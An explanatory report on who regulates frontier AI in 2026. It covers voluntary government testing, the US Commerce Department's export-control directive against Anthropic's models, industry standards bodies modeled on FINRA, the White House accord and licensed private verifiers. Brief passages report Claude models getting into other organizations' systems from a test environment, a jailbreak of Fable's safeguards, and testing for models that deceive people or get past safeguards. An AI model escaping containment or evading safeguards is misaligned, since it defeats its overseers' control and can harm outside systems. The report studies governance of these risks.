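# Industry and International Bodies Regulating Frontier AI in Place of National Regulators

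## Who regulates frontier AI now, and what national regulators lack

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the few companies that build them. Most of those companies are American or Chinese, but people use the models everywhere. A rich country usually has an agency that can test medicines or airliners and a law that keeps them off the market until the agency approves them. Almost no country has both for frontier AI. Companies, private auditors and international organizations have begun or offered to do parts of a regulator's work instead, and people disagree about whether they should.

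A regulator sets standards, tests products against them, licenses those that pass, inspects companies, handles incidents and enforces the rules. One body can do one of these jobs well while nobody does another. The table shows who did each job for frontier AI in December 2026, excluding China. METR and Apollo Research are private organizations that test models by agreement with the developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the American government's testing body. Britain's counterpart is the AI Security Institute. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models for the EU.

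| Function | Who performs it | What obliges a developer to take part |
|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | Developers, for themselves; the EU, through its AI Act and a code of practice | The AI Act; the code binds only companies that sign it |
| Testing | Developers; METR and Apollo Research; CAISI and the AI Security Institute | Law in the EU and Korea; elsewhere, only the developer's own agreement |
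| Licensing | Nobody as a standing task; the US Commerce Department, for two models, in June 2026 | An export-control letter to one company |
| Inspecting | The AI Office, after release; elsewhere, independent auditors under a voluntary accord | The AI Act; elsewhere, a promise |
| Handling incidents | The AI Office, which receives reports; developers, which publish accounts of their own incidents | The AI Act; a California statute |
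| Enforcing | The AI Office, through fines; the Commerce Department, through export controls; US states with their own statutes | The same laws |

Most of the activity is testing, and nearly all of it requires the developers' consent. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to renegotiated ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the model is capable of. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that all of this is voluntary.

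The public also learned of incidents in 2026 because companies chose to disclose them. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organizations' systems from a test environment, and OpenAI and Meta made similar disclosures, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. That accord, which six companies signed at the White House in September, adds a promise of independent audits but no new legal requirement.

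An outside body substitutes for a national regulator when it performs a regulatory function in the regulator's place. The same organization can also assist regulators. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes METR in both roles. METR has a contract to help the EU's AI Office with methods for assessing loss-of-control risk, the risk that people can no longer correct or shut down a system. This is assistance because the AI Office keeps the decision. METR also tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements with developers in countries where no authority can require such tests, and there it is the closest thing to a regulator. Evaluators in this position complain that access is inconsistent and that they get days to test a model when they want weeks.

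National capacity is the staff, knowledge, money, access to the models and legal power that a state needs to perform a function itself. Accountability is a body's duty to explain its decisions to someone who can judge them and impose consequences. Publication alone is not enough. When a company publishes an account of its own security incident, it explains itself to nobody in particular, and it need not face consequences if the account lacks detail.

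A state, rich or poor, is weak for a given function if it lacks the power, expertise or will to perform it. Britain lacks power. Its AI Security Institute runs some of the most demanding tests in the world, but it has no statutory mandate and can test only the models that companies choose to submit. Kenya could end up short of expertise. A bill before its parliament would create an AI commissioner with enforcement powers, who would still have to find people able to test a frontier model. The United States lacks the will to set up a standing regulator. It has skilled testers and, as events in June 2026 showed, formidable legal powers. But Sriram Krishnan, then or until recently the senior AI adviser at the White House, told the *Financial Times* that "there will not be an FDA for AI", according to TechCentral.

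### What governments without a frontier developer have enacted

To find out how common these weaknesses are, Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions, none of which hosts a frontier AI company: the EU and nineteen countries and territories, including Australia, Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers reviewed the original text of statutes, decrees, official guidance, national strategies and pending bills. They extracted every provision bearing on general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities (and detecting breaches), and reporting serious incidents. If they completed a search and found nothing, they recorded the absence as a finding. An outside expert then checked the results for each jurisdiction.

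The 101 instruments examined contain 382 provisions. Only 85 of these, or 22 percent, are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil account for more than half of those. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own. Raw counts can also mean little. The United Kingdom has twelve binding provisions, a high number for this sample, but all twelve come from two statutes on online safety and crime, and none puts a duty on the company that built the model.

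The 22 percent figure also reflects where the text is rather than how strong the rules are, because the researchers made one record for each section of a document, so a long guideline counts for more than a short statute. The definitions also draw heavily on the EU's AI Act, which favors the EU. The overall picture holds despite these limits, and it is starker for evaluation alone. The researchers counted 136 provisions on evaluation across sixteen jurisdictions, of which six are binding. Four of those six require someone to carry out an evaluation, and only two of the four apply to model developers: Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of Korea's Framework Act.

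By Schwab and colleagues' count, the EU and Korea are the only jurisdictions in the sample that impose a binding evaluation duty on developers. Their abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU does so, but the count seems more reliable. Korea's duty appears to be narrow. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. Korea's threshold is ten times higher, and a model must also meet a state-of-the-art test and a severity test to be covered.

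European law requires developers to put models that carry systemic risk through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately attack a model to find its failures, but even this law does not require anyone other than the developer to be involved. Across the sample, 90 of the 136 evaluation provisions include self-assessment. Most of the provisions also specify neither a benchmark nor a failure condition, so a developer could comply fully without anyone having defined what counts as failing.

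Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI: the EU, the United Kingdom, Canada, Germany, France, Switzerland, India, Australia, Singapore, Korea and Japan. Only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds, while the other ten bodies can measure and advise. For example, if the British institute concluded that a model was dangerous, it could publish that finding but could not make the developer change the model.

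Schwab and colleagues interpret this as a gap in authority rather than capability, which would be easier to fix because a parliament can grant authority quickly. But their data cannot rule out a gap in capability, because they coded only each body's legal powers, not its staff, budget or technical skill.

Another assessment suggests that national regulators also lack capability. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November report led by Zeng Yi in Beijing and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh in Cambridge, scored the readiness of 24 countries on 22 indicators in six dimensions, using public information up to the end of August. Most did fairly well on institutions and organization but worse on technical safety and evaluation, verification and compliance, and accountability. Fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for tasks such as reporting incidents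 and sharing near misses, or limiting what a deployed system may do. So governments have founded institutions that often cannot yet do much. Contributors include Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and other companies with a stake in the subject, and the report warns against reading the scores as a ranking. Like the mapping, it is also limited by its reliance on documents rather than observation of regulators at work.

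That blind spot matters because a rule's formal status can differ from its actual force. Japan has no binding law on general-purpose AI, yet a Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", and a supplier that ignores it may lose government business. The mapping also excludes defense and national security law, which is sensible because much of it is secret. But if the mapping had covered the United States with the same exclusion, it might have missed the year's most forceful act of AI regulation.

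### Whether release in the United States needs approval

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gives several agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, with the director of the National Security Agency deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". In the same 60 days, the agencies must design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before they plan to release them to "other trusted partners", whom the government may help choose. Press accounts tend to describe this as 30 days before public release, which comes later. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for releasing a model.

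Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licensing requirement anyway, by other means. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a public version of its more powerful Mythos 5 with added safeguards. On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that it must apply for an individually validated license before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. Newstimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter from a copy seen by Bloomberg. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic.

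The US government's letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

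Lutnick did not specify what had gone wrong. Anthropic understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable's safeguards, and said that the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known software flaws that rival models could also find. The company has an obvious interest in that account, but the government offered the public no other at the time. American officials, the British institute and private testers had all probed Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and officials reportedly raised no objection to the release, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* describes. The testing did not settle whether the government would intervene, because a different part of the state, which had the power to act, did so on other grounds.

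The Commerce Department already had this power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it privately inform a company that a particular export needs a license. It has done so fairly often to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes using the power to cut off every foreign national in the world as unprecedented. Members of Congress questioned the action in a letter released by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the department, told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the directive and that the law required no such review, according to S&P Global (2026). His testimony provided only limited accountability because it came about a month after the directive was issued, when it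 no longer had any effect.

It no longer had any effect because the department had backed down in two steps. On June 26 it let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of named organizations. According to the letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models. The letter did not explain what that meant. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls entirely, writing in a post reproduced by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that a license "is no longer required".

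Meanwhile, the White House had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners, and OpenAI had agreed. *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer" and that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement. OpenAI launched the model generally on July 9.

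The press accounts differ on whether the government approves releases. According to The Decoder's headline, the rollout requires government approval. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, 2026) cites two unnamed people for the claim in its title, but also cites a White House official who denied that the government approves releases.

No general rule in the United States requires government approval to release a model. From June 12 to June 30, two models from one company were subject to a license requirement, which on paper applied only to foreign nationals. For GPT-5.6, the government made a request, which OpenAI accepted. People who say approval was required are describing real pressure. Lutnick reportedly called Altman to warn him against going ahead before more agencies had signed off.

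The executive order protects developers less than its wording first suggests. Section 3(c) limits only what section 3 authorizes, and section 5 preserves every power that agencies already hold under other laws, including export control. The Commerce Department can therefore send another letter at any time. *License To Model*, a legal analysis published on Mondaq, describes the voluntary framework as backed by the threat of immediate export controls. That seems right, although no developer appears to have tested that threat so far.

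The framework itself is harder to judge because the White House has kept it secret. Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies went to Washington on August 4 to review a draft, according to Forlini (2026), *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The administration finalized it that month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on October 13, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, could not establish which models it covers or who may read it. The order rules out using section 3 to create a compulsory license, but it does not stop a company from making promises about its releases, as Anthropic did in June, and outsiders cannot know whether any company has.

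Other efforts may yet close some of the gap. The law firm Pillsbury notes that California and New York have passed laws on frontier models. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that several federal bills were still pending at the start of December. The heads of several AI companies back a plan for an industry-funded standards body.

The June directive showed other governments that they do not control their access to frontier models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how businesses and public bodies in allied countries lost both models without warning and had no remedy in their contracts. The paper is mainly about cyber defense, but the point also applies to regulation. Access to the models is part of national capacity, because even an institute with highly skilled staff in Canberra or Nairobi cannot test a hosted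 model that Washington has made its developer switch off.

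## An industry-run standards body

Anthropic and OpenAI both objected to the US government's interventions of June 2026 as excessive for the safety problems officials had identified, though neither asked the government to stay out. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says the industry complained that the reviews were ad hoc. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a rough alternative that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had agreed on by mid-July. Outsiders would test frontier models before release, and one body would set standards, certify compliance and limit access to models it judged too dangerous. Under most versions, the industry would fund that body and fill some of its seats. The usual model is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private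 organization that regulates American brokerage firms under the supervision of a federal agency.

### The case for letting the industry do it

Thomas (2026), a Harvard law student, makes one of the fullest arguments for an industry-run standards body in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. Thomas argues that a developer that spends longer on safety releases its models later, loses customers, and may then lose the investors who would have paid for the next model. Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new releases, explaining that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". OpenAI shortened its pre-deployment testing. If the same rules bound every developer, none would lose its place in the market by being cautious.

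An industry-run body could also recruit experts more easily than a government regulator. To judge a frontier model, a regulator needs to know how the developer trained it and what the internal tests found. Much of this is secret, and some is unwritten and known only to the people who did the work. Government pay scales and recruitment rules make those people hard for governments to hire. An industry-funded body could pay them market salaries and, as Google has proposed, get them security clearances so they can also see classified material.

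The third argument is that a standards body could replace a test as soon as it became outdated, whereas a legislature cannot revise a statute with every generation of models. Thomas thinks rules written for GPT-3 would have needed substantial revision for GPT-4. The tests have to come before release, because suing a developer afterwards is no substitute if the harm is a pandemic. A company can also plan a launch if it knows which tests it must pass and how long they take, which Anthropic could not do in June.

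This is a good case for a body funded and staffed by the industry, but a weaker one for giving the industry seats on the board. Google's precedents include the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of listed companies. It is funded by industry fees and not bound by government pay scales, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints its board. The best argument for industry seats is that rivals know where to look for each other's shortcuts and have a motive to find them.

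### How FINRA works

The SEC has governed financial markets through self-regulatory organizations since 1934. A company that wants to list its shares can choose between stock exchanges with different rules, but every brokerage firm, and every registered representative who works for one, must belong to FINRA to trade securities. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms.

FINRA drafts the rules for its members, and the SEC has the final say. A minor or uncontroversial change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it. The public then has 60 days to comment, during which the SEC can reverse the change. A wholesale revision goes out for public comment first and takes effect only after the SEC approves it, which often takes a few months. Among other things, the rules cover how firms treat customers, supervise employees, keep records and guard against money laundering.

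FINRA's staff monitor the firms, examine them and investigate suspected violations. If they find a violation, FINRA can fine the firm, order it to compensate customers, suspend it, or bar it permanently, which puts it out of business. A firm that disputes the decision appeals within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. Industry fees cover FINRA's $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's.

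The system has failed in ways that matter for AI. In 1994 economists noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq market, whose own association regulated them, rarely quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide, at customers' expense. The SEC responded by requiring more varied boards, with seats reserved for the public, and a majority of FINRA's directors must now be independent of the industry. Bernie Madoff's fraud later prompted FINRA to open a whistleblower office. Thomas thinks a new body could apply these lessons from the start, and points out that the SEC has repeatedly concluded that the model's advantages outweigh its weaknesses. The SEC has a stake in that conclusion, since it would have to do the work itself if FINRA did not exist.

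Less of the FINRA model carries over to AI than the frequent comparisons suggest. An AI body would have perhaps a dozen members, each with great political influence. Thomas accepts that this concentrates power, but thinks a supervising agency could watch a dozen companies far more closely than the SEC can watch thousands. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, whose three contributors include former AI chiefs from the National Security Agency and the federal standards institute, raises two harder problems. First, a body with early access to every frontier model would soon produce findings that were themselves national security assets, which FINRA's examiners have never done, and would become a prime target for spies. Second, there is no settled science of testing frontier models, so an AI examiner may pass a model on a test that does not measure the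 danger, whereas a FINRA examiner can check a firm's books against a rule.

### From FARO to the Standards Authority

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already coordinates its members' work on risk management. In April 2026 every major frontier developer except xAI belonged to it. Thomas wants Congress to turn it into an AI equivalent of FINRA, because only a statute can give it the legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight it lacks. For example, if a model scored above a set threshold on the Forum's test for biological risk, its developer would have to submit results from further tests before release. If the developer released the model anyway, the Forum could suspend the model and fine the company, and a new federal agency could sue if the Forum did nothing. That agency would also have the final say on rules and penalties, partly because the Constitution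 limits how much power Congress can give a private body.

Google took up the idea in June in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), which links to Thomas's article and proposes a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. Any company that had developed a frontier model would become a member. The initial threshold for a frontier model could be 10^26 computing operations in training, until the FARO or the federal standards institute replaced it with a measure of what a model can do in cyberattacks or in making chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The board would combine independent directors with industry representatives, and a federal agency, perhaps Commerce, Treasury or Energy, would supervise the FARO.

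In the short term, the FARO would do much less than FINRA. Each developer would publish its own safety framework, and an auditor hired by the developer would check once a year whether the developer had followed it. The auditor would work from a predefined set of documents, such as the summaries developers publish with their models. The developer could respond to the findings and plan corrections before the auditor finalized the report, which would go to the FARO in confidence. Before releasing a materially new model, the developer would attest that it had followed its framework. Auditors might have to examine the models themselves, but only once the FARO had adopted technical standards.

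As precedents, Google cites bodies that "write and enforce binding rules on their members", but it does not name a penalty that a FARO could impose. *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026), the blog post that introduced the paper, calls the audits voluntary. Some of the precedents are also loose comparisons, such as the American Medical Association, which doctors need not join and which does not license them.

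The paper would also limit a FARO to threats to national security and public safety, leaving chatbots, jobs, privacy and copyright to existing law, with some amendments. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI governance plan draws the boundaries of what counts as harm* objects that this lets Google help decide what counts as an AI problem. The division is defensible, since testing for bioweapons and protecting children from chatbots need different skills, but a company is a poor choice to make it when its own products fall into both categories.

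Hassabis published a more demanding plan on July 14. He was then chief executive of Google DeepMind and is now its chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes a Standards Body that would test models itself, with federal agencies and the national laboratories, instead of relying on auditors who read documents. It would look for dangerous skills in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get past its safeguards. A model would count as frontier-class if it exceeded certain benchmark scores, regardless of its country of origin or whether its developer had released it for anyone to download. Startups and academics with less capable models would be exempt.

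At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models up to 30 days before release. Once the assessment had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass it before deployment in the United States. The plan sets no date for this change, and Hassabis does not say who would decide that the assessment had proved itself. The developers would help design the early tests, which the body would update perhaps every quarter. Later the body would write its own tests and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. In a serious enough situation, it could also coordinate a slowdown among the developers. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) leads with this power.

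Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the plan, and within days Bloomberg reported that the administration had a similar one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop it, and the White House chief of staff was reviewing it, but President Trump had not yet reviewed it. The administration's plan would create a regulator that reported to the SEC. It was unclear which tests the regulator would run, who would fund it, or how the SEC would handle companies that were still privately held, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. David Sacks, an outside adviser to Trump, was already complaining that America was "tying itself in knots", in part by pushing for government approval of models.

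*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plan got no further than a draft executive order, which failed to win enough support inside the administration. Even a signed order would probably have given the standards body less authority than FINRA, whose authority over brokers comes from a statute.

On September 15, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's proposal, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described a plan for a body with no government oversight, which the three companies hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards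 for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. It is not known what it could do to a company that ignored it. As of early December, no launch had been confirmed.

### The White House accord

On September 29, days after news of the Standards Authority broke, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord that commits each company to four layers of control. The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. An internal team makes sure that this monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator independently assesses whether it works. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord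 on super intelligence* quotes much of the text.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. For now there is no penalty for breaking the accord. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) adds that the text does not specify who chooses the auditors or which standards they apply. An auditor who checks whether controls are "operating as intended" is judging them by the company's own intentions, so a developer with weak controls that worked as designed could get a clean report.

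The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to set minimum internal standards for those controls. According to the White House statement quoted by CNA, the companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by that date. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards they would presumably audit against. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. If the Standards Authority does not launch before 2027, the companies will have chosen their first auditors before it can certify any.

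### How the versions compare with FINRA

| Body or agreement | Membership | Who approves the rules | Sanctions | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Compulsory for all brokerage firms | The SEC | Fines, restitution, suspension, permanent bar | Industry fees |
| Google's FARO | Any company that has developed a frontier model | The FARO, subject to a federal agency's veto | None named | Industry |
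| Hassabis's Standards Body | Developers of models above set benchmark scores; taking part is voluntary at first | The body, under federal oversight | None at first; later, no US deployment for a model that fails | Mostly industry |
| The administration's plan | Not made public | The regulator would report to the SEC, whose role was unclear | Not made public | Undecided |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are the founders | No government body | Not made public | Not made public |
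| White House accord | Six signatories | Each company sets its own internal standards | None | Each company hires its own auditor |

The most important difference from FINRA is membership. A developer that disliked a ruling by the Standards Authority could apparently just leave the Authority, while a broker who dislikes a FINRA ruling can appeal or leave the business. The Authority's founders would also still be competing with companies that never joined, so the race that Thomas set out to end would continue. Other industries have a long record of testing whether voluntary bodies can hold their members to commitments.

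Like FINRA, the proposed bodies would be funded by their member companies, but they would have far fewer members. If members paid equal shares, each of 3,000 firms would supply about 0.03 percent of the budget, while each of a dozen AI companies would supply about 8 percent, enough for the body to notice the loss if one left. The Council on Foreign Relations compares the arrangement to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when the issuers of securities paid the agencies that rated them. It recommends that only money from outside the industry pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean, while the companies fund shared testing equipment. None of the proposals in the table divides funding this way.

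### The antitrust problem

Competitors who agree to delay their products risk breaking antitrust law, whatever their motives. FINRA can coordinate standards of conduct among rival firms because Congress authorized the arrangement by law. A body that the companies set up by themselves does not have that legal protection.

In his September 11 appeal for slower AI development, Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" between competitors. Four days later, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust enforcers, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, as The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reported. Ferguson was speaking personally and did not name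 Anthropic. On this view, the regulation keeps new competitors out, and the exemption lets the established ones stop competing with each other.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel". Hanley and Rao call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). Thomas counters that frontier models already cost billions of dollars to build, so the cost of compliance would hardly keep anyone out. But Gomez also objects to a few companies with similar commercial interests writing the rules, which could favor those companies even if compliance were inexpensive.

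OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver. The company had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. Several antitrust experts agreed with him, pointing to an earlier statement by US authorities that companies may share cybersecurity information. They are probably right about conversations and common tests. But Amodei's slowdown and Hassabis's emergency power would require an agreement to hold back models, which raises a different antitrust question.

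In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put that harder case to a group of antitrust experts. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes them without names and gives no tally, so it offers only a sample of opinion. Almost none wanted Congress to write a special exemption. The most common view was that existing law can separate genuine safety cooperation from collusion, but that guidance would help, such as a letter in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a specific plan. One respondent doubted that the law lets safety excuse a loss of competition at all, and cited a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that public safety justified its ban on competitive bidding. Another wanted the government to regulate the developers directly.

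If these experts are right, the Standards Authority could probably write tests and certify auditors under existing law. Telling its members to stop training would be much harder to defend legally. The White House accord would not protect it, because a president's encouragement does not exempt competitors from antitrust law. The accord's signatories have promised to meet regularly to agree on standards, and Andrew Ferguson is a vice chair of the task force that oversees their progress.

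## Licensed private verifiers

An industry body needs rival companies to agree on rules, which creates antitrust risk. Under another proposal, each developer would deal separately with an outside checker. The government would set a safety level and license several private organizations to check whether developers met it. These organizations would compete for the developers' business. Some proponents call them private regulators, while most recent bills call them independent verification organizations (IVOs). Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, adds that such an organization could pass safety lessons between developers, who might break antitrust law by sharing them directly.

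### The market Hadfield and Clark propose

Gillian Hadfield, now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, released the first version of this idea in December 2019, three years before ChatGPT. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) starts from two weaknesses in how governments handle AI. Legislatures and agencies cannot turn broad aims into technical requirements quickly enough, so they leave the details to industry standards bodies, which end up settling questions that are political rather than technical. For example, an international standards document on bias in AI offers statistical measures of discrimination, although judges, juries and specialized regulators normally decide questions of discrimination.

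Under this scheme, the government keeps the political choices by setting the outcome that regulation must achieve. The outcome can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety. Private regulators, which can be companies or nonprofits, apply for licenses by showing that their methods achieve the outcome. Every company in the field must hire a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one and can switch. The regulator's contract with the company and its authorization from the government give it the power to impose requirements and collect fines.

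Private regulators all have to achieve the outcome the government sets, so they are supposed to compete on cost and efficiency rather than leniency. The government audits their results. In banking, for instance, it could sample transactions from all the banks that use one private regulator and measure how much money laundering got through. It could then suspend, restrict or revoke that regulator's license.

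Hadfield and Clark mainly want to attract investment in AI testing. Developers already pay for adversarial testing, but they choose its goals themselves. If the law required them to buy it from independent companies, investors would have a reason to fund better testing methods, and the government would have a say in the goals of the testing.

In one worked example, on biological weapons, the government would announce a date by which every frontier developer had to hire a licensed testing company. An expert group would judge applicants for licenses against a general principle, roughly that their testing should give high confidence that nobody outside a government could use the model to get better at producing certain toxins. The group would decide what "high confidence" meant, re-examine the licensed companies fairly often, and add firmer metrics as knowledge improved.

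The scheme is much harder to run for bioweapons than for cars. Road accidents are common enough to count, so a government can find out whether one private regulator's clients' cars crash more than another's. But it cannot rank testing companies by how many biological attacks their clients' models made possible, at least not in time to be useful. The expert group would have to judge the companies' methods instead, which would take much of the knowledge a public regulator would need to run the tests itself. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would have to hire more technical experts, and say their model would reduce this problem but not remove it.

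The scheme is attractive for countries without a frontier developer. A private regulator could hold licenses from many governments, each of which would set its own required outcomes. A poorer country could license a regulator that richer countries already audit, and benefit from their oversight while keeping the right to reverse its decision. But the poorer country would still need a law requiring developers to buy the regulator's services, and a market valuable enough that developers would rather comply than leave.

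### The voluntary versions

Ball, who later worked in the White House science office, names Hadfield and Clark's work among his main inspirations but, unlike them, would make participation voluntary. A developer could ask a licensed private body to certify that it met the body's safety and security standards, and the body would audit it once a year. Certification would protect the developer from tort liability, the duty to compensate people for injury or damage, when users misused its models to cause harm.

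Ball argues for this shield on the grounds that intelligence is a platform, like electricity or the telephone. Victims of phone fraud cannot sue the phone company. Courts often ask whether a company could reasonably have foreseen a harm, and almost any human wrongdoing is a foreseeable use of intelligence. Without a shield, Ball expects judges and juries with no expertise to write the first real safety standards, in whatever order lawsuits arrive. The shield would not cover developers that were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or harm from a developer's own use of a model, such as when a model escapes a test environment. Legislators could also limit the shield to harms below a set amount, such as $500 million.

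To stop developers from choosing the most lenient certifier, Ball proposes a collective penalty. If a government commission revokes a certifier's license, every developer that the certifier covers loses its shield, including those that did nothing wrong. This gives developers a reason to avoid a certifier known to be lax. However, the penalty becomes harder to use as a certifier grows, because a commission might well hesitate to expose half the industry to lawsuits over one client's failure. Ball calls the penalty a blunt instrument and wants the commission to use it only for serious misconduct.

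Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow when he wrote the paper, has turned the idea into model legislation and is campaigning for it in the states. Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* describes a voluntary seal of approval for models that meet outcomes a government sets after public consultation. A state could add legal protection to attract developers.

Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* reports on a February 2026 workshop in Paris, where panelists said that industry demand for independent checks was still too weak and that venture capitalists were reluctant to invest. They mostly blamed a lack of visibility. A simpler explanation is that developers gain little from a seal their customers don't ask for. Hadfield and Clark would create demand by law, while Ball would offer developers a liability shield as an incentive.

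### What legislatures have done

Section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) creates a pilot program that lets the state's Department of Consumer Protection approve up to five IVOs from October 2027. The program covers AI models in general and ends in March 2031. The department must run it with its existing funds.

The act departs from a central part of the theory because the state does not set the outcomes. Each applicant lists the harms it intends to check for and proposes a definition of acceptable risk, along with metrics and targets. The department can reject an application, but it starts from a standard written by the organization it is supposed to supervise. According to an analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026), an earlier bill would have used the pilot to check compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy. The final version refers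 to "best practices" instead, which gives the IVOs more discretion.

Developers do not gain much either. The developer of a verified model can show the court its verification if someone sues over an injury or property damage, but only if the lawsuit concerns a risk the IVO was approved to check. The developer cannot use it against the attorney general or a state agency. It also loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a correction the IVO required. The department must evaluate the program by the end of 2028, which leaves only 15 months to approve IVOs, attract developers and see results.

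| Design | Who sets the outcomes | Who licenses | Who pays | What the developer gains | How a verifier loses its license |
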